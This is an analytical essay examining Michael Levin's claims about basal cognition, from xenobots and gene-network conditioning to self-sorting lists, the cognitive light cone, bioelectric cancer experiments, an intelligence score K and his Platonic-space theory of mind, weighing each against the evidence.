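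The two marks differed, so they were not just a general reaction to being disturbed. But the filmed changes in swimming came from only four xenobots exposed to the extract and five exposed to ATP. ATP outside a cell is also a common sign that a neighbour has burst, and the extract presumably contains much the same spilled contents, so the cells' responses to both may be very old even though the xenobot's body is new.

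The experiment did not test learning, which would require a second dose or repeated gentle stimuli. The experiment that gave spaced pulses to human kidney cells did not test learning either.

Levin's group has also built biobots with neurons. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, implanted cells that would become neurons into frog biobots as the biobots formed. The cells matured and sent branches through the interior, some reaching towards the surface, and the resulting "neurobots" moved in more complex ways than biobots without neurons. Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System* presents them as a way to see what a nervous system looks like in a body it did not evolve for. Giving both kinds of biobot the same learning test would show what the neurons add.

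### Gene networks that can be conditioned

A living cell always contains unknown parts that might explain its behaviour, so Levin's group also uses computer models in which every part is known. Some are models of gene networks, sets of genes that switch one another on and off through their products. Biswas and colleagues reported in 2021 that simulated gene networks could show several kinds of memory, including Pavlovian conditioning, without any change in their connections. In most artificial neural networks, by contrast, learning changes the strength of the connections.

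A hypothetical gene network shows how this is possible. Its two inputs are a signal and an outcome, like the bell and the food in Pavlov's experiments with dogs. It has a response gene, R, and a memory gene, M. R switches on whenever the outcome is present, and also when the signal is present while M is on. M switches on only when the signal and outcome occur together, and its product then keeps it on.

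| Step | Signal | Outcome | M at the end | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signal alone | yes | no | off | off |
| 2. Outcome alone | no | yes | off | on |
| 3. Both together | yes | yes | on | on |
| 4. Signal alone | yes | no | on | on |

The network ignores the signal in step 1 and responds to it in step 4, even though its rules have not changed. The memory is held in the activity of M, much as in Lisman's self-tagging kinase. Any network that can settle into more than one stable state can in principle store a memory this way.

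Biswas and colleagues looked for learning in published models that other biologists had made to describe real cells, rather than in networks designed to learn. A follow-up, *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, tested 35 biological networks and 500 random ones. For each network, a program tried every way of assigning the roles of signal, outcome and response to the genes, which gives 6 assignments for three genes and 720 for ten. With so many attempts, some assignments could fit by luck. The result would be far more persuasive if someone picked an assignment from the model, gave living cells the two matching drugs together, and found that one drug alone then had the same effect as both.

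If some of the random networks can be conditioned, selection is not necessary for that ability. But Biswas and colleagues found more memory in biological networks than in random ones, and took this as a sign that selection favours it. On their evidence, networks may have a little memory without selection, and evolution appears to have added more.

Researchers outside Levin's group have also proposed that gene networks could learn. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, so nothing in theory confines associative learning to neurons. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013) models associations in gene networks that resemble those of stressed bacteria. *Engineering Basal Cognition* designs its habituation circuits from well-understood genetic parts so that they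 could be built in *E. coli*. It also finds that circuits that habituate more strongly give a weaker initial response. But all of these circuits were designed to learn, so they cannot show that learning arises without selection or design.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied an even simpler system: the common algorithms that programmers have used for decades to put lists in order. Normally one program controls the whole list. Here each number was a "cell" that followed its own copy of a rule, as a loose model of organs moving into place along a body. Under the rule called bubble sort, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.

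The researchers also "froze" some numbers to imitate damaged cells. A frozen number could not start a swap, though in some runs its neighbours could still move it. In lists of 100, the self-sorting versions ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled ones. With one frozen but movable number, bubble sort made no errors, because either member of a pair can start the swap and so a healthy neighbour can move the frozen number. If two frozen numbers are side by side in the wrong order, neither can start the swap.

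More surprisingly, the researchers claim that the lists showed "delayed gratification", which they define as temporarily moving away from a goal to get closer to it later. They measured progress by "sortedness", the share of numbers that are larger than the number to their left, counting the first number as in order. The effect can be seen in a list of just four numbers.

| List | Swap made | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
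|---|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | start | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 4 and 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 and 1 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 4 and 3 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50. The score for delayed gratification is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall, which here is (50 − 25) / 25 = 1. The fall seems to make the larger rise possible.

The last column counts every pair in which a larger number stands anywhere to the left of a smaller one. Each swap corrects one such pair and leaves all the others as they were, so the count falls by exactly one every time. The dip in sortedness comes from the measure, which compares only immediate neighbours.

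A defender could answer that this is true of every successful detour. A dog that walks away from its food to get round a fence is also making progress, measured by the length of the remaining route. But the dog has to move against the cues that normally guide it, such as the sight and smell of the food, and so did the slime moulds that escaped from the U-shaped barrier. A number in the list never moves against its cue. It swaps whenever its rule requires it and cannot detect how sorted the list is.

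Zhang and colleagues recognised that the setbacks might be mere wandering, so they checked whether setbacks grew with the number of obstacles. The score for bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three, and the score for a second rule, insertion sort, rose from 1.10 to 1.19, so damage does change the route a list takes. But most of the score was there with no frozen numbers, centrally controlled versions showed the same trend, and a third rule, selection sort, showed no clear trend.

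They also tested mixed lists, in which each number was randomly assigned one of two rules. Neither rule took account of which rule a neighbour followed, yet numbers with the same rule tended to cluster midway through sorting. At the start, the chance that neighbours shared a rule was 50 per cent. With bubble and selection sort, it peaked at 72 per cent, against 65 per cent in a control where the numbers were labelled as two groups but all followed the same rule. For the other two pairs of rules, the peaks were 4 and 12 percentage points above their controls.

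The researchers suggest that the clustering occurs because some rules are faster than others. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps, while the others need about 2,450, so numbers that follow it reach their places first and are together there for a while. A further experiment, in which clusters could last because many numbers had the same value, fitted this explanation. Nobody wrote the clustering into the program, and few people would have predicted it, but it follows entirely from the rules.

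### Is a by-product enough?

The clustering illustrates the main objection to the argument from absent selection well. Selection gave frog and airway cells beating cilia, sticky surfaces and the ability to close wounds. In a dish, such cells form balls that swim, heal and push things about, and no new principle is needed to explain why. Levin said in 2021, as quoted by Freethink, that the cells "re-purpose their genetically encoded hardware, like cilia".

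One reply is that this explanation comes only after the event. Gumuskaya and colleagues argue that no current model could have predicted that airway cells would help neurons to bridge a gap. They also note that xenobots and anthrobots move in similar ways despite their very different genomes, which they attribute to general laws of self-assembly. Over successive half-minutes, a circling xenobot keeps circling 95 per cent of the time and a circling anthrobot 92 per cent. But both are balls driven by cilia, and the arrangement of the cilia would produce this movement in any species. Whether something can be predicted also depends on how good the models are. Biologists cannot yet predict the effects of many drugs, but they do not infer from this that the drugs have abilities of their own.

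A better reply is that selection may have favoured flexibility itself. Embryos and wounds vary, so cells that could cope with unfamiliar neighbours would have had an advantage. A biobot's particular behaviour would then be a new use of an old general ability. Similarly, evolution explains well enough why people can learn to ride bicycles, even though their ancestors were never selected for it.

Under this reply, selection is still the ultimate source, but the argument rightly shifts from where a behaviour came from to whether it is intelligent. A lack of selection history tells us little about that, since snowflakes are also organised without having been selected. Cycling is a sign of intelligence because the rider corrects mistakes and can reach the same place another way. Biobots have yet to pass a test of that kind. To pass, they would have to recover their old path after their normal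 behaviour was blocked, for example by stopping the cilia on one side, and do so by some means other than regrowing the cilia.

### Labels and laboratories

Another objection is that a word from psychology can fit almost any process if the definition is loose enough. "Delayed gratification" in a list of numbers is the clearest example. Zhang and colleagues also write that the clusters in their mixed lists "aim for a specific parameter value", though they had observed only that the clustering levelled off at a certain value, as the temperature of a cooling cup of tea does.

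Levin and his collaborators reply that they use such words in a deliberately minimal sense. Zhang and colleagues define a goal as a state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles. They also argue that the words lead researchers to run experiments they would not otherwise have thought of. This is a fair defence of "conditioning" in gene networks, because the term suggests a testable treatment in which patients take a harmless drug together with a harsh one until the harmless one works alone. The argument is a poor defence of "delayed gratification" in sorting, because counting the wrongly ordered pairs explains more without the term.

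Another concern is that most of this work comes from one network of collaborators, centred on Levin's laboratory at Tufts and Josh Bongard's at the University of Vermont. The collaborators also disagree about what they have made. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" as not technical enough, Kriegman treats it as another name for a reconfigurable organism, and Levin calls xenobots proto-organisms.

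Other laboratories have confirmed the basic biology of swimming ciliated balls. Gumuskaya and colleagues describe three protocols developed elsewhere that also turn human airway cells into balls with cilia on the outside, although those researchers wanted models of the lung and did not study how the balls behave. *AggreBots* (2025), from a separate project, describes biobots made by joining ciliated tissues, whose movement depends on how the builders combine the tissues. But the results that bear on intelligence, the neural bridges and the lasting traces of embryo extract and ATP, still rest on small samples from Levin's own group.

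## Levin's framework: nested agents and the cognitive light cone

Levin explains two-headed flatworms, self-correcting tadpole faces and biobots with a single theory, Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME). He intends it for comparing minds of any make-up, whether evolved, engineered or a mixture of the two. Levin (2022) notes that biologists can explore its hypotheses about voltage and body shape without accepting that minds are everywhere. The parts of the theory can therefore succeed or fail separately, and some have much more evidence than others.

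### No sharp line between mind and mechanism

TAME begins with gradualism, the view that mental abilities come in degrees and had no sudden beginning. Levin argues that everyone was once a single egg cell, and that embryologists know of no step at which an embryo suddenly acquires a mind. He also thinks it absurd that, at some point in evolution, parents without true cognition had offspring with it. Engineers can also combine living and artificial parts, from a person with a few electronic implants to a robot with a few human brain cells, and no percentage of living tissue marks the point where a real mind begins. Levin concludes that researchers should ask how much cognition a system has, and of what kind.

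Levin also argues that human goals must have evolved from minimal versions, and he proposes simple feedback loops like the thermostat's as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. According to the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, even a bowling ball has "nano-goals", because it rolls downhill without anyone guiding it.

The arguments support the first conclusion better than the second. A property can develop by small steps and still be absent at the start. Wings evolved gradually, for example, but the distant ancestors of birds could not fly at all. Levin replies that anyone who denies that an egg cell has goals must explain when goals appear. But the correct explanation may be vague. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, even though newborns are not adults. Levin therefore needs another reason to attribute goals to cells, and he finds it in engineering.

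### Choosing the tool that works best

Levin ranks systems by their "persuadability", meaning the kind of intervention that changes their behaviour most efficiently. Changing how a mechanical clock behaves requires altering its gears, while changing how a thermostat behaves only requires turning the dial. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to a good argument. Researchers determine by experiment where a system belongs on this scale. If training predicts and controls its behaviour better than rewiring does, they should treat it as something that learns. The Levin Lab's website states that "Cognitive claims are just engineering protocol claims."

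Choosing the right tool can save a lot of work. A trainer can teach pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing how their brains work. Levin doubts that anyone alive today will see engineers produce the same behaviour by controlling the birds' neurons one by one. The test can also rate a system as having little or no cognition. Levin does not say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition improves on thermodynamics.

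Levin describes this test as a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. A chess player can predict a computer's next move this way without knowing anything about its program. Levin's version covers controlling a system as well as predicting it. It also includes strategies, such as changing a set point, that fall between treating the system as purely physical and treating it as having beliefs.

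Levin and Dennett applied the idea to biology together in *Cognition all the way down* (2020). They observe that biologists readily say cells copy DNA and attack invaders, but do not think this commits them to talking about purposes. They recommend treating cells and tissues as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)", because they argue that bioengineers who try to micromanage every cell in an organ will fail. According to El Dispensador's *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), the essay also sets limits on what cells can do. Most people mean much more by a mind than an unthinking agent, so the essay is more cautious than the phrase "mind everywhere" suggests.

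Levin rejects Morgan's canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by higher faculties when lower ones will do. He thinks underestimating a system is as serious an error as overestimating it, and calls the fear of overestimating "teleophobia". The two positions conflict less than he implies. A failed attempt to train a tissue loses a few months, so it makes sense to be generous about which experiments to run. But anyone who claims that the tissue has learned must still exclude simpler explanations, as the canon demands.

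### Problem spaces and nested problem-solvers

People recognise intelligence most easily in things that move about, such as a crow or a rat in a maze. Levin argues that cells solve problems by moving through other kinds of space, where a "space" is the full set of states a system could be in. In the space of gene activity, each gene is one dimension and each pattern of activity is a point. In anatomical space, each point is a possible body shape. Levin therefore describes flatworms that regrow barium-tolerant heads as navigating the space of gene activity. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, add that a learning system also revises its map of the space as it moves through it.

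Scientists can plot anything that changes as a path through some space, so describing a system this way is not evidence that it solves problems. Levin's claim depends on cases in which a system reaches the same end state by a different route. His best example is the newt's kidney tubule, a fine tube whose wall is normally eight to ten cells around. When researchers made newts with abnormally large cells, fewer cells formed a tube of the usual size. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to enclose the channel, a different mechanism with the same result.

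This is better evidence of flexibility than a tissue that stops growing at the right time. But something outside the cells, such as fluid pressure or the surrounding tissue, might set the channel's width, with cells of any size wrapping around it. Researchers could test this by changing the pressure and seeing whether the cells restored the normal width.

Levin calls the body a "multiscale competency architecture", in which molecular networks, cells, tissues and organs each solve problems at their own level. A higher level can change the options available to the parts below it so that they do something useful by following their own local tendencies, without having to direct every detail. Levin compares this to a dieter who locks the refrigerator at night and puts the keys where the dieter, hungry and lazy at midnight, will not bother to look.

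Levin cites two kinds of evidence that groups of cells act as units. In frog embryos, each side of the body normally switches on its own left or right set of genes. When researchers disturb this process, a side may switch on the wrong set at random, but all its cells switch on the same one. When researchers gave a few cells an ion channel that produces the voltage typical of a future eye, those cells recruited neighbours and built an eye, even in the gut or tail.

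Both results show cells coordinating, which is necessary but not sufficient for a larger agent. The atoms in a magnet also line up without pursuing anything. The eye experiment supports the claim that a tissue can carry out a complex task after a simple signal, but it doesn't show that making an eye is the tissue's goal, since a switch that starts a fixed sequence would have the same effect.

### The cognitive light cone

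Levin argues that bodies contain agents within agents, so he needs a way to compare them. In physics, an event's light cone is the region of space and time that it can affect or that can affect it, given that nothing travels faster than light. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, borrowed the term for the largest region of space and time over which a system can pursue goals. The Moon is outside a dog's cone, even though the dog can see it, because the dog can't try to affect it.

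| System | Largest goal, on Levin's account | Reach in space | Reach in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell | Keeping its own chemistry within healthy limits | Micrometres | Minutes |
| Salamander limb tissue | Rebuilding a whole limb, then stopping | The length of a limb | At least as long as regrowth takes |
| Dog | Influencing events around it | Its neighbourhood | Less than two weeks |

A human's cognitive light cone is far larger. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, give the example of someone working to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond their own lifetime.

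The time axis is harder to apply than the drawing suggests. A system has a distant goal only if it does something now because of a state that will come later. Levin credits healthy body tissue with a horizon of decades because it keeps repairing the body for up to a hundred years, which would give a person's skin a longer horizon than a dog has. But skin replaces the cells it is losing now, and a thermostat that runs for forty years doesn't have a goal forty years away. A dog burying a bone comes closer to having a distant goal than skin does. The evidence on regeneration doesn't show that tissue does anything because of a later state.

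Pezzulo and Levin concede that the two-axis picture is a "useful approximation". They add further dimensions, such as the complexity of the goals and the variety of means for reaching them, and point out that the dimensions need not increase together. A honeybee, for example, navigates over long distances but seems to plan only a short time ahead. Two agents can therefore each have the larger cone in some respect, with no fact about which is larger overall. The cone is useful for asking what a system's goals concern and how far away they are, but it doesn't yet give a measurement.

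### How cells could join into a larger self

Levin argues that small cones merge into large ones through gap junctions, which connect neighbouring cells. A hormone acts through a receptor on the cell's surface, so the cell can in effect treat it as a signal from outside. Calcium that enters through a gap junction has nothing to mark where it came from, so the cell responds as if whatever caused the signal had happened to it.

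Levin calls this a partial "mind meld". Cells that share their internal signals can't keep fully separate records of the past, so they come to act on a common one. As a network, they also detect events over a larger area than any single cell could, and can combine information from distant places.

The mechanism is plausible, and the shared voltages in planarians show that such coupling affects anatomy. But coupling alone does not create a larger goal. Gap junctions also join heart muscle cells and let a beat spread across the heart, yet explaining the beat does not require attributing a goal to the muscle. For a larger self to exist in Levin's sense, the connected group must also have a set point that none of its cells has alone.

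### Cancer as a shrinking self

Levin applies this idea to cancer. A cell whose gap junctions close stops sharing signals with its neighbours and treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. In his view, cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, which also work for themselves but belong to a larger self. A cancer cell's goals also cover a shorter time, since the tumour keeps growing even though this may kill both it and the host within a year. Levin predicts that cutting communication between cells can trigger cancer and restoring it can suppress cancer.

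His laboratory has tested the idea on *Xenopus*, the frog whose cells also make xenobots. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, injected RNA for cancer-causing genes into one cell of a 16-cell embryo. Up to half of these embryos develop tumour-like growths. When the researchers also hyperpolarised other cells, making them more negative inside, the share of embryos with growths fell by 29 to 44 per cent, depending on the gene and the method. Each group contained more than 200 embryos. The treatment worked even when the hyperpolarised cells were far from those making the cancer protein.

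In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (2016), Chernet, Adams and colleagues then used light-activated proteins to hyperpolarise the tumour cells themselves. About a third fewer embryos developed growths. When the team waited until growths had formed, 31 per cent more tadpoles lost them with light than without it.

These results show that voltage influences tumours. In his 2019 paper, Levin counts such experiments as confirmation of his prediction about communication, but the 2014 results fit a simpler explanation that doesn't require a tumour cell to rejoin a larger self. Chernet and Levin traced the effect to butyrate, a small molecule that gut bacteria make. Voltage changes how much butyrate crosses cell membranes, and butyrate slows cell division by blocking an enzyme that alters the tags on histones.

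The voltage pattern is not specific to cancer either. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, a review, reports that human breast cells normally rest at about −60 millivolts and breast cancer cells from patients at about −13. But depolarising cut planarians gives them extra heads, not tumours, according to another review, *The Bioelectric Code*.

A more direct test is to open or close the gap junctions. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, first used a dye to check whether the frog tumours were isolated from the body. The dye passed from tumour to healthy tissue in all five embryos tested, so the tumours were not isolated. The team then blocked gap junctions in different places, which should have made cancer more common if isolation causes it.

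| Gap junctions | Embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
| Normal | 35% |
| Blocked on the tumour's side | 28% |
| Blocked throughout the embryo | 29% |
| Blocked on the opposite side only | 19% |

Blocking communication made tumours less common everywhere. Adding junctions that stay open, either throughout the embryo or away from the tumour, made them more common by 6 to 11 percentage points.

To explain this, the team proposed that the left and right halves of an embryo send each other signals that restrain growth. A half with blocked junctions can't detect the other's signal, so it sends a stronger one, which suppresses the tumour on the opposite side. The researchers chose several of the model's numbers, such as a 50 per cent stronger signal, so its close match to the data is not surprising. But the model predicted that blocking would matter most when the two injections were on the left and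 right rather than the back and belly, and a further experiment confirmed it.

Other evidence is mixed. Mice lacking one gap-junction protein develop liver tumours 25 times as often as normal mice, as Levin's account predicts, but some breast cancer and melanoma cells use gap junctions to spread. Communication between cells clearly matters in cancer, but it does not always hold cancer back. The frog results in particular contradict the simple version of the shrinking-self theory, and the model that explains them is based on the content of a signal rather than the size of a self.

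### A score for intelligence

The psychologist William James described intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), try to turn this into a number. They specify a problem by listing the states a system can be in, the moves open to it, the moves that are impossible, how it evaluates a state and how far ahead it looks. They then compare its search with a random one:

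K = log₁₀ (cost of a random search / cost of the system's own search)

The comparison can use time, energy or number of steps. If a random search needs 10,000 steps and an animal needs 100, the ratio is 100 and K is 2. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means a further tenfold reduction.

Their real example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards cyclic AMP. They estimate, from measurements of how amoebae wander when nothing attracts them, that a cell searching at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They put the directed journey at 100 seconds, so K is about 2.2. That journey time looks too short, because these amoebae usually crawl at about 10 micrometres a minute. At that speed the trip takes 600 seconds and K is about 1.5.

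Their other case is the flatworm that regrows its head in barium. About 2,700 of its genetic sequences changed activity, and Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to find the right ten. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try a new one every 30 hours, and calculate that trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The real worm took 37 days, so K is about 21.

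### How far the score depends on the baseline

The paper describes its worm estimate as very conservative and acknowledges that K is only as good as the random search used for comparison. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the choice of random search matters, while keeping the paper's figures for the number of cells, the length of a round and the 37 days.

| Assumption about the search | K |
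|---|---|
| Any 10 of the 2,700 responsive sequences (the published case) | 21 |
| Any 10 of all 138,026 sequences in the worm's catalogue | 38 |
| Any 10 of the 132 genes that differed in the 2026 barium study | 8 |
| Any 5 of the 2,700 | 9 |
| Any 10 of the 2,700, but a million combinations work | 15 |
| One helpful gene at a time | −0.5 |

The last row applies if each of the ten changes helps a little by itself and cells copy changes that have helped. With 100,000 cells, all 2,700 genes can be tried in a single round. Ten rounds take 12.5 days, less than the worm needed, so the worm scores slightly worse than this simple procedure.

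Chis-Ciure and Levin could rightly object that a search which keeps its successes is no longer random. But a score of 21 rules out only cells that try whole combinations blindly and get no feedback until all ten genes are right, like someone guessing every digit of a combination lock at once. Biologists don't think cells do this. The plausible alternative to an intelligent search, described in the section on flatworms, is that several ordinary feedback systems each correct one disturbance, and K can't distinguish between the two.

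Researchers also can't use the scores to compare species. The amoeba's 2 and the worm's 21 differ mainly because the amoeba's baseline is a walk across a dish and the worm's is a count of gene combinations. They could still use K to compare two strains of amoeba on the same task, since any error in the baseline would cancel out.

Comparing the cell with the best possible searcher that has the same information avoids some of the trouble. *E. coli* climbs gradients within a factor of two of the fastest speed such a searcher could reach. This comparison measures how well the cell uses what it detects, and it doesn't depend on how badly a random searcher would do.

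### Would a stone score?

Suppose a stone rolls straight down a slope 1,000 steps long. By the rule used for the amoeba, a random walker would need roughly a million steps, the square of the distance. The stone's K is therefore 3, which is higher than the amoeba's. A river running to the sea would also have a high K.

Chis-Ciure and Levin require the random search to obey the same constraints as the system. If gravity is a constraint, the random walker can't wander uphill either, and the stone's advantage largely disappears. But the amoeba's receptors make it extend towards cyclic AMP, and if that chemistry counts as a constraint, its score also falls to about 0. Someone has to decide beforehand which causes belong to the system's own search and which belong to its circumstances. There is a good reason to draw the line where Chis-Ciure and Levin do, because the receptors are part of the cell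 and natural selection shaped them, whereas gravity is not part of the stone. However, that reason comes from biology and isn't in the formula.

Levin accepts that even the stone has a goal, in a minimal sense. An engineer who builds a roller coaster has to get the car up the hill but doesn't have to drive it down, so Levin thinks it is useful to say that the car has the goal of going down. This is consistent, but it means that a positive score doesn't separate minds from falling objects. If the slope is long enough, the score even wrongly ranks a falling object above a mind.

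James's idea separates organisms from falling stones better than the formula does, because it requires a system to reach the same goal by different means. A stone that hits a ledge stays there, while the slime moulds that met a U-shaped barrier backed out and went round it. The amoeba calculation includes no obstacle, so it measures speed along one route. A better test would measure K before and after blocking the usual route. A flexible system's score would fall somewhat, while a stone's would collapse because the stone would never arrive.

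### Are useful goals real goals?

Levin's whole framework rests on the claim that a system has goals if goal-based tools help engineers predict and control it well. The obvious objection is that false models can be useful. Navigators can find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists.

Levin answers that all scientific concepts are metaphors and the only question is how much each one helps. His laboratory's website illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rule, and someone could predict every square without noticing them. But people who recognise gliders can use them to build a working computer, which someone tracking only the squares would never think to do.

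The example is good evidence that higher-level descriptions can describe something real. Voltage is a biological instance, because Levin's group can produce the same anatomical result with different ion channels and different ions as long as the tissue reaches the right voltage. That justifies treating voltage as the important variable, as engineers do with pressure in a boiler. Calling it a goal also requires evidence that the tissue corrects departures from it.

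Levin also holds that the level of cognition depends on the observer, so that judging a system's intelligence is partly an intelligence test for the judge. Taken strictly, this has the odd implication that if biochemists could predict cells well enough without speaking of goals, the cells would lose their goals without changing at all. Elsewhere Levin writes of recognising the "true features" of systems, which suggests that the goals were there whether or not anyone found them useful. He can treat ascribing goals as only a choice of tool or as a discovery about cells, but evidence that it is useful supports the first view much more directly.

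Levin also cites the experiments his framework has inspired as support for it, but a mistaken idea can inspire good work too.

### What would count against it

Experiments cannot test some parts of the framework. According to the Levin Lab's website, the argument for basal cognition does not depend on what any particular organism can do, because evolution guarantees that intermediate cases existed. If researchers look for intelligence in a tissue and find none, Levin can say that they searched the wrong problem space. Both replies may sometimes be correct, but together they protect the general claim from every negative result.

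The more specific hypotheses can be refuted, as the frog tumours showed. The most important untested one in the 2022 paper is that researchers could train tissues to build particular shapes, using nutrients or endorphins as rewards and shocks as punishments. Levin wrote that his laboratory was working on it. In a fair experiment, researchers would feed one group of regenerating tissues whenever they grew in the chosen direction, and give a second group the same food at the same times however they grew. Food by itself can change growth, so only a difference between the groups would be evidence of training.

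If many such experiments found no difference, tissue would belong at the thermostat's level on Levin's scale, where changing a system's set point changes its behaviour but rewards do not. He allows for this in principle, since he says only experiments can place a system on the scale.

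## Levin's claim that minds are non-physical patterns

TAME treats goals as something researchers can find and use, but does not explain where they ultimately come from. Since 2025 Levin has offered an answer that goes well beyond TAME. He thinks the patterns guiding bodies and behaviour exist outside the physical world, in what he calls Platonic space, after Plato's theory that perfect forms exist apart from the things that resemble them. Levin (2025), in *Platonic space*, compares a body to a pointer, in computing a small piece of data that gives the location of something stored elsewhere. On this view the mind is the pattern, and the brain is the interface through which it acts on the world, not what produces it.

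Levin published the full version in September 2026 as "Ingressing Minds", in the journal *Philosophies*. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead used "ingression" to mean the entry of timeless forms into actual events. Levin applies the term to embryos, biobots and machines, so he thinks these patterns are not limited to living things.

His argument has four steps:

1. Mathematical facts shape physical events but are not physical themselves.
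2. Newly built living things have abilities that neither natural selection nor their builders gave them.
3. The best explanation is an ordered space of non-physical patterns, which physical things can draw on.
4. Some of the patterns in that space are minds.

In *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026), Levin starts from mathematics and denies that he holds this position only because of xenobots, as some people think. He writes that he has doubted physicalism, the view that everything is physical, for more than forty years, but began to say so publicly only in 2025, when he thought the idea could guide experiments.

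### Does mathematics do anything?

Levin points out that physicists could not do the work of mathematicians, because no measurement reveals whether a number is prime. Different physical constants at the Big Bang would not have changed the answer either. He also thinks people discover such facts rather than invent them. Someone who starts with a few basic assumptions about sets will eventually arrive at the number *e*, about 2.718, and has no choice about its value.

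Coyne (2026), in *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, replies that mathematical regularities are only results of human assumptions. This is compatible with Levin's position up to a point. People invented the rules of chess, yet they can't decide whether White can force a win from a given position. Levin suggests that little in his argument would change if humans generated the patterns, since researchers would still have to study them. But this would weaken his argument more than he allows, because patterns that exist only through human thought could not have guided frog cells before humans existed.

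The harder question is whether mathematical facts make anything happen. Levin calls them "free lunches" for evolution. *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), a post on the philosopher Matt Segall's website, quotes an example in which evolution searches for a triangle of a particular shape. Once it has found two angles, it doesn't need to search for the third, because the angles must add up to 180 degrees.

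Two angles of a triangle determine the third only on a flat surface, however. A triangle on a globe with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. The angles must add up to 180 degrees if the surface is flat, but whether it is flat is a physical matter. Levin can correctly answer that this conditional statement holds whatever the physical world is like, but the statement alone does not produce a triangle.

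Philosophers of mathematics often argue about the North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime, and one proposed explanation is that a prime cycle helps the insects avoid predators with shorter cycles. A predator that peaks every four years could meet a 12-year cicada at every emergence, but would meet a 13-year cicada only once in 52 years. If this is right, the fact that 13 is prime seems to help explain the length of the cicadas' cycle. A critic can reply that the explanation needs only the years in which cicadas and predators met, and that "prime" is a compact way to describe them. Philosophers have not settled this, so Levin's first step is a respectable position but not an established result.

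### What Levin means by a cause

Philosophers who believe in non-physical mathematical objects usually hold that such objects cause nothing, as Closer To Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* points out. Dualists, who think the mind is not physical, have a similar problem explaining how it moves the body. Levin offers one answer to both problems in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*. He proposes that mind relates to body as mathematics relates to physics, so anyone who accepts that mathematics shapes the physical world has already accepted that something non-physical can affect something physical.

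Whether mathematical facts can be causes depends on what counts as a cause, and Levin gives two definitions. By the first, A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened rather than something else. Mathematical facts may well meet this definition, but only because it treats explaining something as causing it. It therefore doesn't address the worry that a fact might explain something without acting on it.

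Under the second, stricter definition, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, A causes B if changing A would have changed B. Levin thinks his patterns meet this definition too, but it is hard to see how. To apply it to the cicadas, someone would have to make 13 divisible by another number and see whether the insects fared worse. That is impossible, and the first step of Levin's argument relies on its being impossible. Comparing 13-year cicadas with 12-year ones doesn't help, because that changes the insects and leaves arithmetic as it was.

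Levin also cites software, remarking that a company would never hire a programmer who thought algorithms had no effect on how electrons flow. But the copy of a program that controls a computer is an arrangement of charges in its memory, and wiping the memory stops the program. Two computers can run the same algorithm, which is a good reason to describe it without mentioning the charges but a weaker reason to think that something outside both machines is acting on them.

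### Who paid for the anthrobots?

In the second step, Levin turns to biobots and asks when the work of "computing" an anthrobot was done. Humans and frogs went through millions of years of selection in their surroundings, he argues in Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion 1 with Katrina Schleisman and David Burke*, but anthrobots did not. He finds it unsatisfying to call their abilities emergent, because this would mean that selection for a human also happened to produce anthrobots, and evolutionary theory would then give a less specific explanation of why organisms have the features they do.

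A by-product does not need its own history of selection, though. Suppose that selection has produced ten kinds of cellular part. They allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and evolution may have tried only a few, but the selection that produced the parts also made the other combinations possible. Evolutionary theory explains why genes spread in the conditions that ancestors lived in, and it is consistent with the same genes doing something new in a dish.

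Levin's best reply would be that most untested combinations should do nothing useful, so it is surprising that anthrobots swim and seem to help neurons regrow. How surprising this is depends on how many constructs do nothing. About half the balls in the anthrobot study never moved, and laboratories have little reason to write up a construct that does nothing. To test the claim, researchers would need to build a large, varied set of constructs, record every result, and compare the share that show some ability with the share that models of the cells predict.

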